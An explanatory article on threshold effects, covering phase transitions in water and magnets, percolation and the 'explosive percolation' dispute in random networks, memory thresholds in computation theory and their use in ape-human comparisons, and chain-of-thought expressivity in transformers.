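# Threshold effects: when a gradual increase produces a new ability

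## What a threshold effect is

A threshold effect occurs when a small change in a gradually varied quantity produces a large or new kind of change in what a system can do. Freezing water is an everyday example. As water cools from 20 °C to 1 °C, each degree changes it only slightly. At 0 °C, under ordinary pressure, the same molecules take on a new arrangement and the water turns to ice, which can carry a person if it is thick enough.

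Researchers have described threshold effects in random networks, in the memory of apes and children, in vocabulary growth and in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In some of these cases the system itself changes abruptly, while in others the change may only look abrupt because of how researchers measured it. Distinguishing the two requires a few terms from physics, where the theory is most exact.

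The control variable is the quantity that rises or falls gradually, such as temperature when water freezes. The order parameter measures the structure whose formation marks the transition. In ice, that structure is the regular lattice of molecules, and density, which is easier to measure, can serve as a proxy. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) lists other order parameters, including magnetization for a magnet and the size of a connected cluster in a network that gains links.

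### Jump, kink and steep curve

A graph of water's density against temperature is nearly flat as the water cools towards 0 °C. At 0 °C the line breaks off and resumes about 8 percent lower, because ice is less dense than water. A half-frozen pond has an average density somewhere in the gap, but each part of it is either water or ice. This is a jump, or true discontinuity, in which the order parameter (here, density) skips intermediate values. Physicists call it a first-order transition.

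A kink, by contrast, is a continuous transition, where the order parameter starts from zero without a gap but its slope changes abruptly. For example, when hot iron cools with no other magnet nearby, its magnetization stays at zero until the iron reaches a critical temperature of about 770 °C. As the iron cools further, its magnetization rises continuously from zero, so the graph has a corner at the critical temperature.

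The corner comes from feedback. Each atom in the iron acts as a tiny magnet, or spin, and in the simplest model a spin can point only up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, while heat knocks them out of line. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss simplified the problem by letting each spin respond to the average of its neighbours. With no outside magnetic field, the equation that Kadanoff derives from their approach comes down to

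m = tanh(m × Tc/T)

Here m is the average alignment, from −1 (all down) to 1 (all up), T is the temperature and Tc is the critical temperature. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with a slope of one. Above Tc, a chance alignment produces a weaker alignment among its neighbours and dies out, so the only solution is m = 0. Below Tc, a chance alignment produces a stronger one and grows until the flattening of the curve stops it. Two new solutions appear, one up and one down, and the zero solution becomes unstable.

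These solutions start from zero but rise fast. The equation gives an alignment of about 0.17 at 1 percent below the critical temperature and about 0.53 at 10 percent below. Although it is a poor approximation close to the critical point, it still shows why an experimenter who takes widely spaced readings, and so sees 0 followed by 0.53, might well report a jump.

The remaining shape is the steep curve, a rapid but smooth rise or fall with no special point in it. Water can change this way too. At ordinary pressure, its density drops suddenly when it boils. This drop shrinks as the pressure rises, and disappears at about 220 atmospheres and 374 °C. If water is first compressed beyond that pressure and then heated, its density falls smoothly from that of a liquid to that of a vapour. Lowering the pressure while the water is still hot then produces ordinary steam. So a large difference between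 two states does not prove that a threshold lies between them, because whether the water crosses one depends on how its temperature and pressure change along the way.

### Why real data rarely show a clean break

Kadanoff points out that, strictly speaking, no finite system can have a phase transition. A magnet with N up-or-down spins has 2^N possible arrangements, and its average properties follow from a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field, so any finite sum of them does too. Only an infinite sum can have a break. Physicists took some time to accept this. At a meeting in 1937, the audience could not agree on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

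In a finite system the break is rounded, and the rounding shrinks as the system grows if its parts act together. A single spin in an outside field of strength h has an average alignment of tanh h, which is a gentle S-shaped curve. It reaches 90 percent of full alignment at a field of about 1.5. If 100 spins are coupled so strongly that they always flip together, they respond like one spin a hundred times as strong. Their average alignment is tanh(100h), so a field of 0.015 is enough. With 10^23 such spins, no instrument could distinguish the curve from a vertical line. If the spins don't influence each other, the average stays tanh h however many there are.

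Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) argue in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* that real transitions are "incipient singularities", and that we can judge one by comparing systems of increasing size to see whether they converge on the behaviour of an infinite system. If a curve keeps sharpening around the same point as the system grows, it is a rounded jump or kink. If it is no steeper in a system ten times as large, it is probably just steep.

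The rounding is far too small to notice in a glass of water, but it is noticeable in a few hundred molecules. *How many water molecules are needed to solvate one?* describes work that found ordinary ice mixed with disordered clumps in clusters of 90 to 150 molecules. *Freezing of few nanometers water droplets* gives 275 molecules, a droplet about 2 nanometres across, as the minimum for crystalline ice to form from the liquid. The figures differ, perhaps because "frozen" is partly a matter of degree at this size and the answer depends on which sign of ice one looks for. A child's vocabulary of a few hundred words is closer in size to the droplet than to the glass, so one should expect at most a somewhat blurred transition.

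### Three questions

Three questions help to sort real thresholds from apparent ones. What increases? What new structure forms? Does the break survive a change of measure?

An experimenter can easily raise the temperature of water and leave everything else alone. Changing one thing at a time is much harder with a child, who grows older, remembers more and hears more words all at the same time. A graph against age may show a break without showing which of these changes produced it.

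Answering the second question requires an order parameter, which matters because performance can jump without any reorganization. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give the example of a computer program that works only once it is complete. Adding the last piece takes performance from zero to full. The jump is real, but they don't consider the result emergent, because they reserve that word for cases where a system organizes itself in a new way.

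The way something is measured can create an apparent break. In an exam with a pass mark of 50, a pupil who moves from 49 to 51 goes from failing to passing, though their knowledge has barely changed. The break disappears if you look at the marks instead of the pass list. When water freezes, by contrast, its density, stiffness and molecular arrangement all change at 0 °C. Much of the dispute over language models is about whether they resemble the exam or the water. A measure can also hide a break. If every child in a class advances suddenly but at a different age, the class average rises smoothly.

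### From Hegel to Anderson

The idea of a threshold goes back to the ancient Greeks, who asked whether a single grain makes a heap of wheat, and whether pulling out one hair makes a horse's tail bald. In *Part One of the Encyclopedia of Philosophical Sciences*, Hegel compared these puzzles to water turning to steam or ice and saw the same pattern in all of them. A thing can change in amount within limits and remain what it is, but beyond those limits it becomes something else. In *Science of Logic*, he called a series of these limits a "nodal line" and the passage from one quality to the next a leap.

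Hegel grouped together freezing water and heaps of wheat, which have different answers to the third question. Water freezes at 0 °C regardless of what people call the change. No single grain changes how a pile of wheat behaves, and people could agree to start calling it a "heap" at 50 grains or at 500.

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned the pattern into a general law of nature, the transformation of quantity into quality. Much of his evidence came from chemistry, and not all of it fits. *Anti-Dühring* lists a series of acids in which each molecule has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last. Their boiling points are 100, 118, 140, 162 and 175 °C. Each addition produces a different substance, but the boiling points rise fairly steadily, without a threshold.

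A better example in the same book comes from Napoleon, who compared the disciplined but poorly mounted French cavalry with the Mamelukes, who were superb individual horsemen but fought without discipline. Two Mamelukes were more than a match for three Frenchmen, and a hundred were equal to a hundred. Three hundred Frenchmen could generally beat three hundred Mamelukes, and a thousand always beat fifteen hundred. As the force grows, the French can fight in close formation, which two or three riders cannot do. The change looks abrupt only when it is measured by which side wins, which switches at around a hundred men each. The worth of one Mameluke falls smoothly from more than one and a half Frenchmen to less than two thirds of one, so the French gain their new ability gradually.

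The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its modern form in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the behaviour of large collections of particles. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own concepts. One of his examples is a series of increasingly heavy molecules. Ammonia is a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, does so a tenth as often. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flipping at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. Across the series, a fixed shape appears gradually. Anderson, like Kadanoff later, reserved mathematically sharp transitions for the limit of infinitely many particles, which real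 objects only approach. He ends the essay by crediting Marx with the remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones. The essay has remained influential, and in *Fifty years of ‘More is different’* (2022), eight scientists described emergent phenomena in their own fields.

### New, abrupt and unpredictable

People often use "emergent" to mean that an ability is new, that it appeared suddenly, and that nobody predicted it. An ability can have some of these properties without the others.

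A system gains a new ability when it can do something it could not do at all below the threshold, such as bear a person's weight, rather than just more of what it already did, as when warmer water dissolves more sugar. Krakauer and colleagues tie newness to internal organization. They say a new structure has formed when the whole can be described more simply and the description still predicts what happens. Engineers, for example, can calculate the flow of water from pressure and density and ignore the molecules. This criterion does not require the change to be sudden.

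A sudden change can still be predictable, depending partly on what the forecaster knows. Measurements of water between 20 and 90 °C can't be extrapolated to steam, but someone who had boiled other liquids would expect it. Engels made a related point in *Dialectics of Nature*: the known members of a chemical series allow fair predictions of the next members' boiling points. Dmitri Mendeleev even described the element gallium, including its approximate atomic weight, years before anyone found it. However, by Anderson's count, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, for 30 years before they managed to.

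The best-known definition of emergent abilities in language models, from 2022, conflates these ideas. Under this definition, an emergent ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and therefore could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

### Terms for language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It contains a network of simple computing units, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly those units affect each other. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the model predicts its training text better. The loss is the average error of those predictions, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. A benchmark is a fixed set of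 test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The seed is the random number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, so two models can have the same design and differ only in seed.

Scale, the size of the training effort in parameters, data or computation, is the usual control variable in graphs of what language models can do. It is less simple than temperature. Krakauer and colleagues object that a single axis labelled "scale" combines a great many dimensions, since the training text is full of structure and training sets each parameter individually. They add that a jump in benchmark scores alone cannot show that anything inside the network has reorganized; that requires examining the network's internals.

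## Percolation in random networks

Suppose a million people are all strangers, and someone repeatedly picks two of them at random and introduces them. In network theory, the people are nodes and each introduction is a link. A cluster is a group of nodes in which a chain of links leads from any member to any other. Erdős and Rényi (1960) showed in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* that as links accumulate, the clusters stay tiny for a long time, and then one of them quickly becomes enormous.

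Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, describes a computer run with a million nodes. After 400,000 random links, the largest cluster had 168 nodes. After 600,000 links it had 309,433, so a 50% increase in links made the largest cluster more than 1,800 times as large.

The control variable is c, the average number of links per node. Each link has two ends, so c is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes, n. In Spencer's run, c rose from 0.8 to 1.2. The order parameter is S, the share of nodes that belong to the largest cluster. Percolation is the physicists' term for the formation of a cluster that spans a large system. The name comes from water seeping through a porous material once enough of its pores connect.

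### Deriving the threshold

Assume that the network is very large and has one giant cluster, containing a share S of the nodes. A node lies outside this cluster only if none of its links leads into it. Any two nodes have a link between them with probability c/(n − 1). The chance that a particular other node both belongs to the giant cluster and links to ours is therefore cS/(n − 1). For our node to stay outside, this must fail to happen for all n − 1 other nodes, which has the probability

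(1 − cS/(n − 1))^(n − 1)

As n grows, this approaches exp(−cS). It must also equal 1 − S, the share of nodes outside the giant cluster. So

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

This equation always has the solution S = 0. Plotting both sides against S shows when there is another. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is a curve that starts at zero with a slope of c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve never rises above the line, so zero is the only solution. If c is more than 1, the curve first rises above the line and then crosses it at a positive value of S. The equation for the magnet works in the same way.

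A second argument shows why the positive solution is the right one when it exists. Suppose a search starts at one node and finds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Each node leads on average to c new ones. When c is below 1, the search dies out after an average of 1/(1 − c) nodes, which is 5 nodes at c = 0.8 and 100 at c = 0.99. When c is above 1, the search may still die out early by chance, but with probability S it continues until it has reached a substantial share of the network.

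The same mathematics describes whether surnames survive, a problem Francis Galton posed in 1873. Galton and Henry Watson found the zero solution but overlooked the other one, so they wrongly concluded that every surname must eventually disappear.

We can also expect only one giant cluster, because two would soon merge. If two clusters each held 10 percent of the nodes, every new link would have a 2 percent chance of joining them, so they would stay separate for only about 50 more links.

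There is no simple formula for S, but trial and error with a calculator will solve the equation. The last column gives the chance that a path connects two nodes picked at random. In a very large network this is S², because both nodes must belong to the giant cluster.

| Average links per node (c) | Share in the largest cluster (S) | Chance of a path between two random nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
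| 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

At c = 1.2 the solution is 0.314, or about 314,000 nodes in a million. Spencer's run came within 2 percent of that.

### A kink, not a jump

Just above the threshold, S is close to 2(c − 1), so it is about 0.002 at c = 1.001 and about 0.02 at c = 1.01. The graph of S is continuous but has a kink at c = 1, where its slope changes from 0 to 2.

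Erdős and Rényi nevertheless wrote of a "double jump" in how the size of the largest cluster depends on n, and called it one of the most striking facts about random graphs. Below the threshold, the size is proportional to the logarithm of n, at the threshold to n^(2/3), and above the threshold to n itself. For a million nodes, n^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1 percent of the network. For a billion nodes, it is a million, or 0.1 percent. So the largest cluster at the threshold is bigger in larger networks, but its share of the network shrinks towards zero, as it must in a continuous transition.

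Spencer also followed a network of 100,000 nodes closely through the threshold. The figures below convert those results into approximate numbers of nodes.

| Links | c | Largest cluster | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,700 | 0.91 | 300 | 200 |
| 50,000 | 1.00 | 800 | 800 |
| 52,200 | 1.04 | 2,500 | 1,900 |
| 53,200 | 1.06 | 9,100 | 500 |
| 54,300 | 1.09 | 12,700 | 500 |

At first, several clusters are similar in size. Between 52,200 and 53,200 links, the five largest merge, so the second-largest cluster is then smaller than before. The network's finite size also makes the threshold less sharp. At c = 1.04, the equation for an infinite network gives a share of 8 percent, but the largest cluster in this run had only 2.5 percent. The range of c over which this effect matters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so it is about 20 times narrower in a network of a billion nodes.

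The giant cluster forms over many links rather than from any single one. Bollobás (1984), in *The Evolution of Random Graphs*, proved that when a network has s links more than the threshold, the giant cluster has about 4s nodes, provided s is small compared with the number of nodes but not too small. Each extra link therefore adds about four nodes on average. In a network of a million nodes, it takes about 27,000 links beyond the threshold for the cluster to reach a tenth of the nodes.

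The later links in Spencer's million-node run were no different from the earlier ones. If you removed 200,000 of the 600,000 links at random, you would have an ordinary random network with 400,000 links and no giant cluster. Removing the first 200,000 or the last 200,000 would have the same result. A link has a large effect only because many others are already in place.

### What the giant cluster makes possible

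At c = 0.8, the chance that a path connects two people picked at random from the million is about 4 in a million. At c = 1.2, it is about 1 in 10. A rumour or computer virus that passes along every link would reach about five people on average in the first network, but could reach more than 300,000 in the second. Researchers have also used percolation to predict when a language model trained on an artificial language will learn.

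Other properties change at the same point. Erdős and Rényi showed that below c = 1 one can almost certainly draw the network on a sheet of paper without any links crossing, and above it one almost certainly cannot. Below the threshold, nearly all clusters are trees, meaning they contain no loops, so losing any link cuts a cluster in two. The giant cluster has many loops, so some of its links can fail without splitting it.

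These measures differ in how abruptly they change. Whether the network can be drawn on paper without crossings switches from yes to no. The share S rises from zero with a sudden change in slope. The chance of a path between two random nodes is S², which rises from zero so gradually that its slope doesn't jump. But all of them change at c = 1, which is good evidence that the threshold is a property of the network and not of the chosen measure.

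A random network has other thresholds. With a million nodes, chains of three nodes first become likely at around 1,000 links, and trees of four nodes at around 10,000. The giant cluster forms at 500,000 links, but the last isolated nodes are likely to have joined it only at about 6.9 million. "Connected" can therefore mean that most nodes can reach each other or that all of them can, which may take many more links.

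### The "explosive percolation" dispute

In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether a small amount of choice could move the threshold. At each step a computer draws two possible links at random, adds one of them according to a fixed rule and discards the other. Béla Bollobás suggested the product rule as the most likely to delay the giant cluster. Under this rule, the computer multiplies the sizes of the two clusters each link would join, then adds the link with the smaller product. For example, it would join two clusters of 5 nodes (product 25) rather than clusters of 3 and 10 (product 30).

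The rule delays the giant cluster. Li, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Explosive Percolation Obeys Standard Finite-Size Scaling in an Event-based Ensemble*, put the threshold at 0.888 links per node, so c is about 1.78 instead of 1. But once the cluster starts to form, it grows extremely fast.

*Explosive percolation in random networks* (Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer, 2009) concluded from simulations that the choice between two links makes the transition discontinuous. The results suggested that, in a network of n nodes, the largest cluster grows from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 within 2n^(2/3) links. For a million nodes, that means growing from 1,000 nodes to 500,000 within 20,000 links, or 2 percent of n. For a billion nodes, the interval is 0.2 percent of n. If this percentage kept shrinking as n increased, an infinite network would jump from no giant cluster to one containing at least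 half the nodes at a single value of c.

Friedman and Landsberg (2009) proposed a plausible mechanism in *Construction and Analysis of Random Networks with Explosive Percolation*. They argued that because the rule slows the growth of large clusters, nodes accumulate in many medium-sized ones, and the network becomes like a powder keg. If a fixed share of the n nodes belongs to clusters of at least k nodes, a number of links proportional to n/k is enough to combine these clusters into a giant one. This number is very small compared with n when k is large.

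In the simulations, cluster sizes at the threshold followed a power law, with clusters of every size and steadily fewer of the larger ones. Physicists associate this pattern with continuous transitions, so it conflicted with the apparent discontinuity. Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*, examined this conflict using a similar rule. They picked two nodes at random and kept the one in the smaller cluster, did the same with a second pair, and linked the two they had kept.

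They simulated this process with 2 billion nodes, and the graph still seemed to have a gap. A closer look at the points near the threshold favoured a continuous curve of the form

S ∝ δ^β, with β ≈ 0.0555

where δ is the distance past the threshold, measured in links divided by n. In an ordinary random network β is 1, so halving the distance halves S. An exponent of 0.0555 is about 1/18. To halve S, one has to come 2^18, or about 262,000, times closer to the threshold.

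A simulation cannot get that close to the threshold, because it cannot add less than one link. Da Costa and colleagues calculated that in a network of 10^18 nodes, a single link past the threshold would already raise S to about 0.1. The same rough calculation gives about 0.3 for their own network of 2 billion nodes. Observing a giant cluster with only 1 percent of the nodes would require a network of around 10^36 nodes. The curve passes through all the small values of S, but over an interval too narrow for any computer to resolve.

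They acknowledged that their simulation could not settle the question, since the data still allowed a jump of up to 0.05. They lowered this limit to 0.005 by numerically solving equations for an infinite network. They then argued mathematically that the transition is continuous if cluster sizes follow a power law at the threshold.

Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, agreed that the transition is continuous but objected that the earlier argument starts by assuming this and analyses only one rule, which is not the product rule. Their proof covers every rule that picks from a fixed number of random nodes at each step.

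The proof that the powder keg cannot form begins by assuming that the largest cluster does jump from a negligible share of the nodes to a substantial one. Slightly before the jump, a number of links proportional to n/k remained to be added. These were too few to gather that many nodes from clusters smaller than k, so a fixed share of the nodes must already have been in clusters of size k or more. Most of these clusters cannot have been much larger than k, or they would have combined into a giant before the supposed jump. A fixed share of the nodes was therefore in clusters of roughly size k. Random links hit clusters of that size rarely enough that a fixed fraction of them survive until the jump.

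The same reasoning applies to every size range. When the jump comes, clusters of about ten nodes must together hold at least some fixed share of the network's nodes, and so must clusters of about a thousand, about a hundred thousand and so on. If that share were 1 percent, 101 size ranges would contain more nodes than the network has. A large enough network has that many ranges, so a jump is impossible.

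"Sufficiently large" means enormous here. If each range covered a factor of ten, 101 of them would require a network of about 10^101 nodes. The proof rules out a jump in the limit, but the transition could still be so steep that it would be indistinguishable from a jump in any real network. An engineer with a network of a billion nodes would be right to treat the change as sudden, but it was a mistake to infer from this suddenness that the change would remain a jump at any size.

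### Why large simulations misled

Simulation studies eventually reached the same conclusion as the proof. *Continuity of the Explosive Percolation Transition* (2011) compared networks of increasing size at carefully chosen points near the threshold and found that the gap vanishes as the networks grow. Santo Fortunato and Filippo Radicchi had earlier interpreted their simulations as evidence of a jump. In *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011), they reexamined the results and found them also consistent with a continuous transition.

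Comparing systems of different sizes is still the right test, but it can require a very large range of sizes. In an ordinary random network, making the network a thousand times larger cuts the largest cluster's share at the threshold to a tenth of its value. For the product rule, the exponents that Li and colleagues measured imply that the same increase cuts the share by only about a third. Someone who compared networks of a thousand and a million nodes, and saw a large cluster in both, could easily conclude that the share was settling at a fixed value.

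Repeated runs could also be misleading. When researchers stopped many simulations at the same number of links near the threshold, the results were bimodal, with the largest cluster big in some runs, small in others, and rarely in between. This resembles a pond at 0 °C, where each part is either water or ice.

Li and colleagues instead traced the two groups to small differences in the number of links at which each run reaches its transition. For a million nodes, their exponents imply that these transition points spread over roughly 1,000 links, while the steepest part of the transition lasts only a few dozen. At any fixed number of links, most runs are therefore either clearly before their transition or clearly past it. When they aligned the runs by the moment at which each one's largest cluster made its biggest single gain, the two groups merged into one.

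### Networks that do jump

True jumps occur in some random networks. Riordan and Warnke noted that their proof does not cover rules where the number of candidate nodes grows with the network. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that jumps occur in a class of processes where each link joins a node drawn from the whole network to one drawn from a restricted set.

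The distinction seemed to be between local information, from comparing a few candidates, and global information about the whole network. Cho (2025), in *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression*, found an exception by allowing existing links to move. After each random link appears, nearby nodes swap their links for ones that lead to smaller clusters, and these changes spread outwards until they stop. On a tree-shaped network this produced a true jump, although only about three nodes on average had to rewire for each new link, even at the threshold.

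## Memory limits and what a computer can recognise

Some psychologists explain the difference between human and ape thinking by how much information each can hold in mind. They base part of their case on a mathematical proof from computer science that a machine with too little memory can recognise only simple patterns. Memory is the control variable here, and the set of patterns the machine can recognise changes with it.

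### Regular and nested patterns

In this theory, a language is any set of strings, and a machine recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string. A language is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it in one pass from left to right. For example, the strings made by repeating ab any number of times form a regular language. The machine only has to remember whether an a or a b should come next, or whether it has already found a mistake, so three states are enough for a string of any length.

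The strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on form a nested pattern, in which putting each string between a new a and a new b produces the next. This is recursion, which means applying a rule to its own output. The English sentence "The dog the cat scratched barked" has a similar structure, with one clause inside another and two nouns before their two verbs.

No fixed number of states can handle nesting of every depth. Suppose a machine has ten states, and we feed it strings of one to eleven a's. At least two of these strings, say those with three and seven a's, must leave it in the same state. It then responds identically to whatever follows, so it gives the same answer for aaabbb, which belongs to the language, and aaaaaaabbb, which doesn't.

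The machine can still handle a limited depth by counting up as it reads the a's and down as it reads the b's. A ten-bit counter can handle a depth of up to 1,023, and an eleventh bit raises this to 2,047. The greatest depth rises with the size of the fixed memory, with no threshold at any particular size.

### The log log n theorem

A sharp threshold appears when memory can grow with the length of the input. The standard model is a Turing machine with two tapes. One holds the input, which the machine can reread but not change. The machine does its working on the other, and only the cells it uses there count as memory. In 1965 Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis proved that if memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of the input, the machine can recognise only regular languages.

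The function log log n grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 2 for an input of 16 symbols, 4 for 65,536 symbols and 6 for about 18 billion billion symbols.

*Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2007) gives a proof by counting. A configuration consists of the machine's internal state, the input symbol it is reading, the contents of its work tape and its position on that tape. For any position in the input, we can list the machine's configuration at each visit. No configuration can appear twice in the list, because the machine would then repeat itself forever. With 4 possible configurations, there are at most 341 different lists. With 8, which takes roughly one more bit of memory, the limit is about 19 million.

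The number of lists therefore rises very quickly with memory, but if memory grows more slowly than log log n, the number of lists still grows more slowly than n. In a long enough input, at least three positions must share the same list. Cutting out the stretch between two of them joins two places where the machine behaves identically, so the machine handles the shortened input as before. With three such positions, at least one of the possible cuts keeps the place where the machine used the most memory.

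If the machine's memory use had no fixed limit, there would be a shortest input on which it uses more than some large amount of memory. The cut would produce a shorter input on which it uses just as much, which is a contradiction. The machine's memory use must therefore stay below a fixed limit, so it has only a fixed number of states. Such machines recognise only regular languages, even if they can reread the input.

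When memory reaches log log n, a machine can recognise other languages. *Sublogarithmic Space*, a set of University of Waterloo course notes, gives the example of strings that list all binary numbers of a given length in order, such as 00#01#10#11. The machine compares each number with the next, digit by digit, and only has to remember which digit it has reached. For numbers with k digits, this takes about log k bits. The string contains 2^k numbers, so k is less than log n, and log k is less than log log n. With ten-digit numbers, the string has 11,263 symbols, but a four-bit counter is enough to track the digit position.

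An invalid input, such as a million zeros, could make the machine build too large a counter. To avoid this, it checks the last digit of every number, then the last two digits, and so on, and stops at the first error.

A machine's memory use either stays below a fixed limit or, on some inputs, grows at least in proportion to log log n, where n is the length of the input.

However, nesting does not begin at the gap. *Space Bounded Computations* (Ranjan, Chang and Hartmanis, 1989) explains that recognising strings like aaabbb requires memory proportional to log n, enough to write down a count of the a's. With less memory, a machine crossing a run of n b's has fewer than n configurations, so it falls into a cycle. Because n! is a multiple of every possible cycle length, adding n! more b's leaves the machine in the same configuration at the end of the run, so it cannot distinguish n a's followed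 by n b's from n a's followed by n + n! b's.

Log log n cells would be enough if someone marked them off in advance. The machine could divide both counts by each prime that fits in the space and compare the remainders, because two different counts leave different remainders for at least one of these primes. Without the mark, the machine cannot determine when it has tried enough primes.

The log log n figure also depends on the machine being able to reread its input. *Tight bounds for the space complexity of nonregular language recognition* (Yakaryılmaz and Say, 2011) gives log n as the minimum memory a deterministic machine needs to recognise any non-regular language if it reads its input only once. A person or an ape listening to a sequence of sounds is closer to this case.

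### More memory, more languages

The 1965 work also produced the space hierarchy theorem. If one memory limit grows faster than another, machines with the larger limit can recognise some language that machines with the smaller limit cannot. For example, machines with n² cells can recognise more languages than machines with n cells. The proof gives a larger machine the description of a smaller one as input. The larger machine simulates the smaller one on that same input and gives the opposite answer, so its language differs from that of every smaller machine.

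The space hierarchy theorem applies only to memory limits that a machine can measure out for itself, which excludes limits that grow steadily but more slowly than log n. From log n upwards, there is an endless series of thresholds, each allowing a machine to recognise languages that it could not recognise with less memory. This gives little reason to expect a single point at which more memory turns a mind into a different kind of mind.

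The psychologists Cantlon and Piantadosi nevertheless cite both theorems in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They argue that humans differ from other primates in their general capacity to process information, and that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. They also point out that many other changes to a Turing machine, such as adding a second work tape, don't expand what it can do.

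### The shortest-program calculation

Cantlon and Piantadosi also calculated what an ideal learner with a small memory could discover. Their learner looks for a short program that generates the data it has seen. For abbabbabb, one such program is

repeat(pair(a, pair(b, b)), 3)

which builds abb and repeats it three times. If each operation, letter and number counts as one symbol, the program has seven symbols and the data has nine. The learner's other operations include alternation and reversal, as well as recursive and logical ones.

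A sequence has a detectable pattern if a program shorter than the sequence can produce it. Otherwise, a learner can do no better than memorise it. Cantlon and Piantadosi compared every possible sequence with its shortest program. They found that short sequences generally had no shorter program, and that patterns became detectable only once the learner could use more than four or five items.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the sequence ABAB to show how a gradual increase in memory could produce a qualitative change. A learner with room in memory for two items sees AB, in which nothing repeats. With room for three, it sees ABA, which could also continue as ABAC. With room for four, it sees AB twice and can guess that the sequence will continue as ABABAB.

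The exact threshold depends on the programming language. In the notation above, the program for ABAB is repeat(pair(A, B), 2), which has five symbols, one more than the data. The program first becomes shorter than the data at ABABAB. But in a language that has a doubling operation and lets letters stand side by side, the program for ABAB is double(AB), which has three symbols, so the pattern is detectable at four items.

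Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That amount is negligible for a string of a million symbols, but for a string of four it can determine whether the program is shorter than the string. Some threshold is likely in any such language, because a program with at least one operation and one letter can't be shorter than a string of two. Its position at four or five items depends on the operations that Cantlon and Piantadosi chose.

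A learner may not need to hold the whole string in memory. While hearing ABABAB one item at a time, it could store in long-term memory that B follows A and A follows B, then predict each item from the one before. Recognising CDCD and EFEF as the same pattern is harder, because the learner has to compare each new item with the one two places earlier, but it still needs to hold only the last two items.

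### Why the theorems don't separate humans from apes

The theorems are harder still to apply to animals because they concern memory that grows without limit as the input gets longer, which no animal has. Working memory, the small store that holds items for the task at hand, has a fixed size in apes and in people. In the theory's terms, both are finite machines, and without outside help both can recognise only regular languages. People do struggle with a second level of embedding, as in "The dog the cat the mouse bit scratched barked".

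The value of log log n grows very slowly, from about 2 for a sequence of 20 items to about 4 for a sequence of a million. The theorem also ignores constant factors, so no experiment with sequences short enough to test on an animal could distinguish a fixed memory from one that grows at this rate.

A counter that gains one bit at a time is a better model for finite minds. More memory allows deeper nesting, but the theory doesn't predict a sharp divide between apes and humans. Whether there is one is a question for behavioural experiments. The deeper limit doesn't apply in the same way to a person with pencil and paper, whose total memory can grow with the problem.

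### Written steps in transformers

Language models can also write things down. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every word can draw on information from other words, but a longer input doesn't get more layers. To carry out more steps in sequence, the model has to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, which it then reads as part of its input on the next pass.

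Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the number of steps a transformer writes changes which problems it can solve. The table combines their results with later ones from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). A step is one written word or symbol, and n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
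|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that allows counting but only a fixed number of consecutive operations |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages and some others, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time limited by some power of n |
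| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

Languages rank differently in difficulty for transformers than for machines with little memory. A transformer can in principle check a string like aaabbb in one pass, because it can count all the letters at the same time. But it probably cannot recognise some regular languages unless it writes out intermediate steps, although this depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture.

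Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of instructions for rearranging them. If every instruction amounts to an even number of swaps, the cups can only be in 60 orders, so a machine with 60 states can keep track of them. But each instruction acts on the result of the last one, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't perform enough consecutive operations to follow a long list.

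In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this task, with lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that wrote down the current order after every instruction solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased these notes before the models answered, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Models trained without notes succeeded only on short lists, though extra layers let them handle somewhat longer ones.

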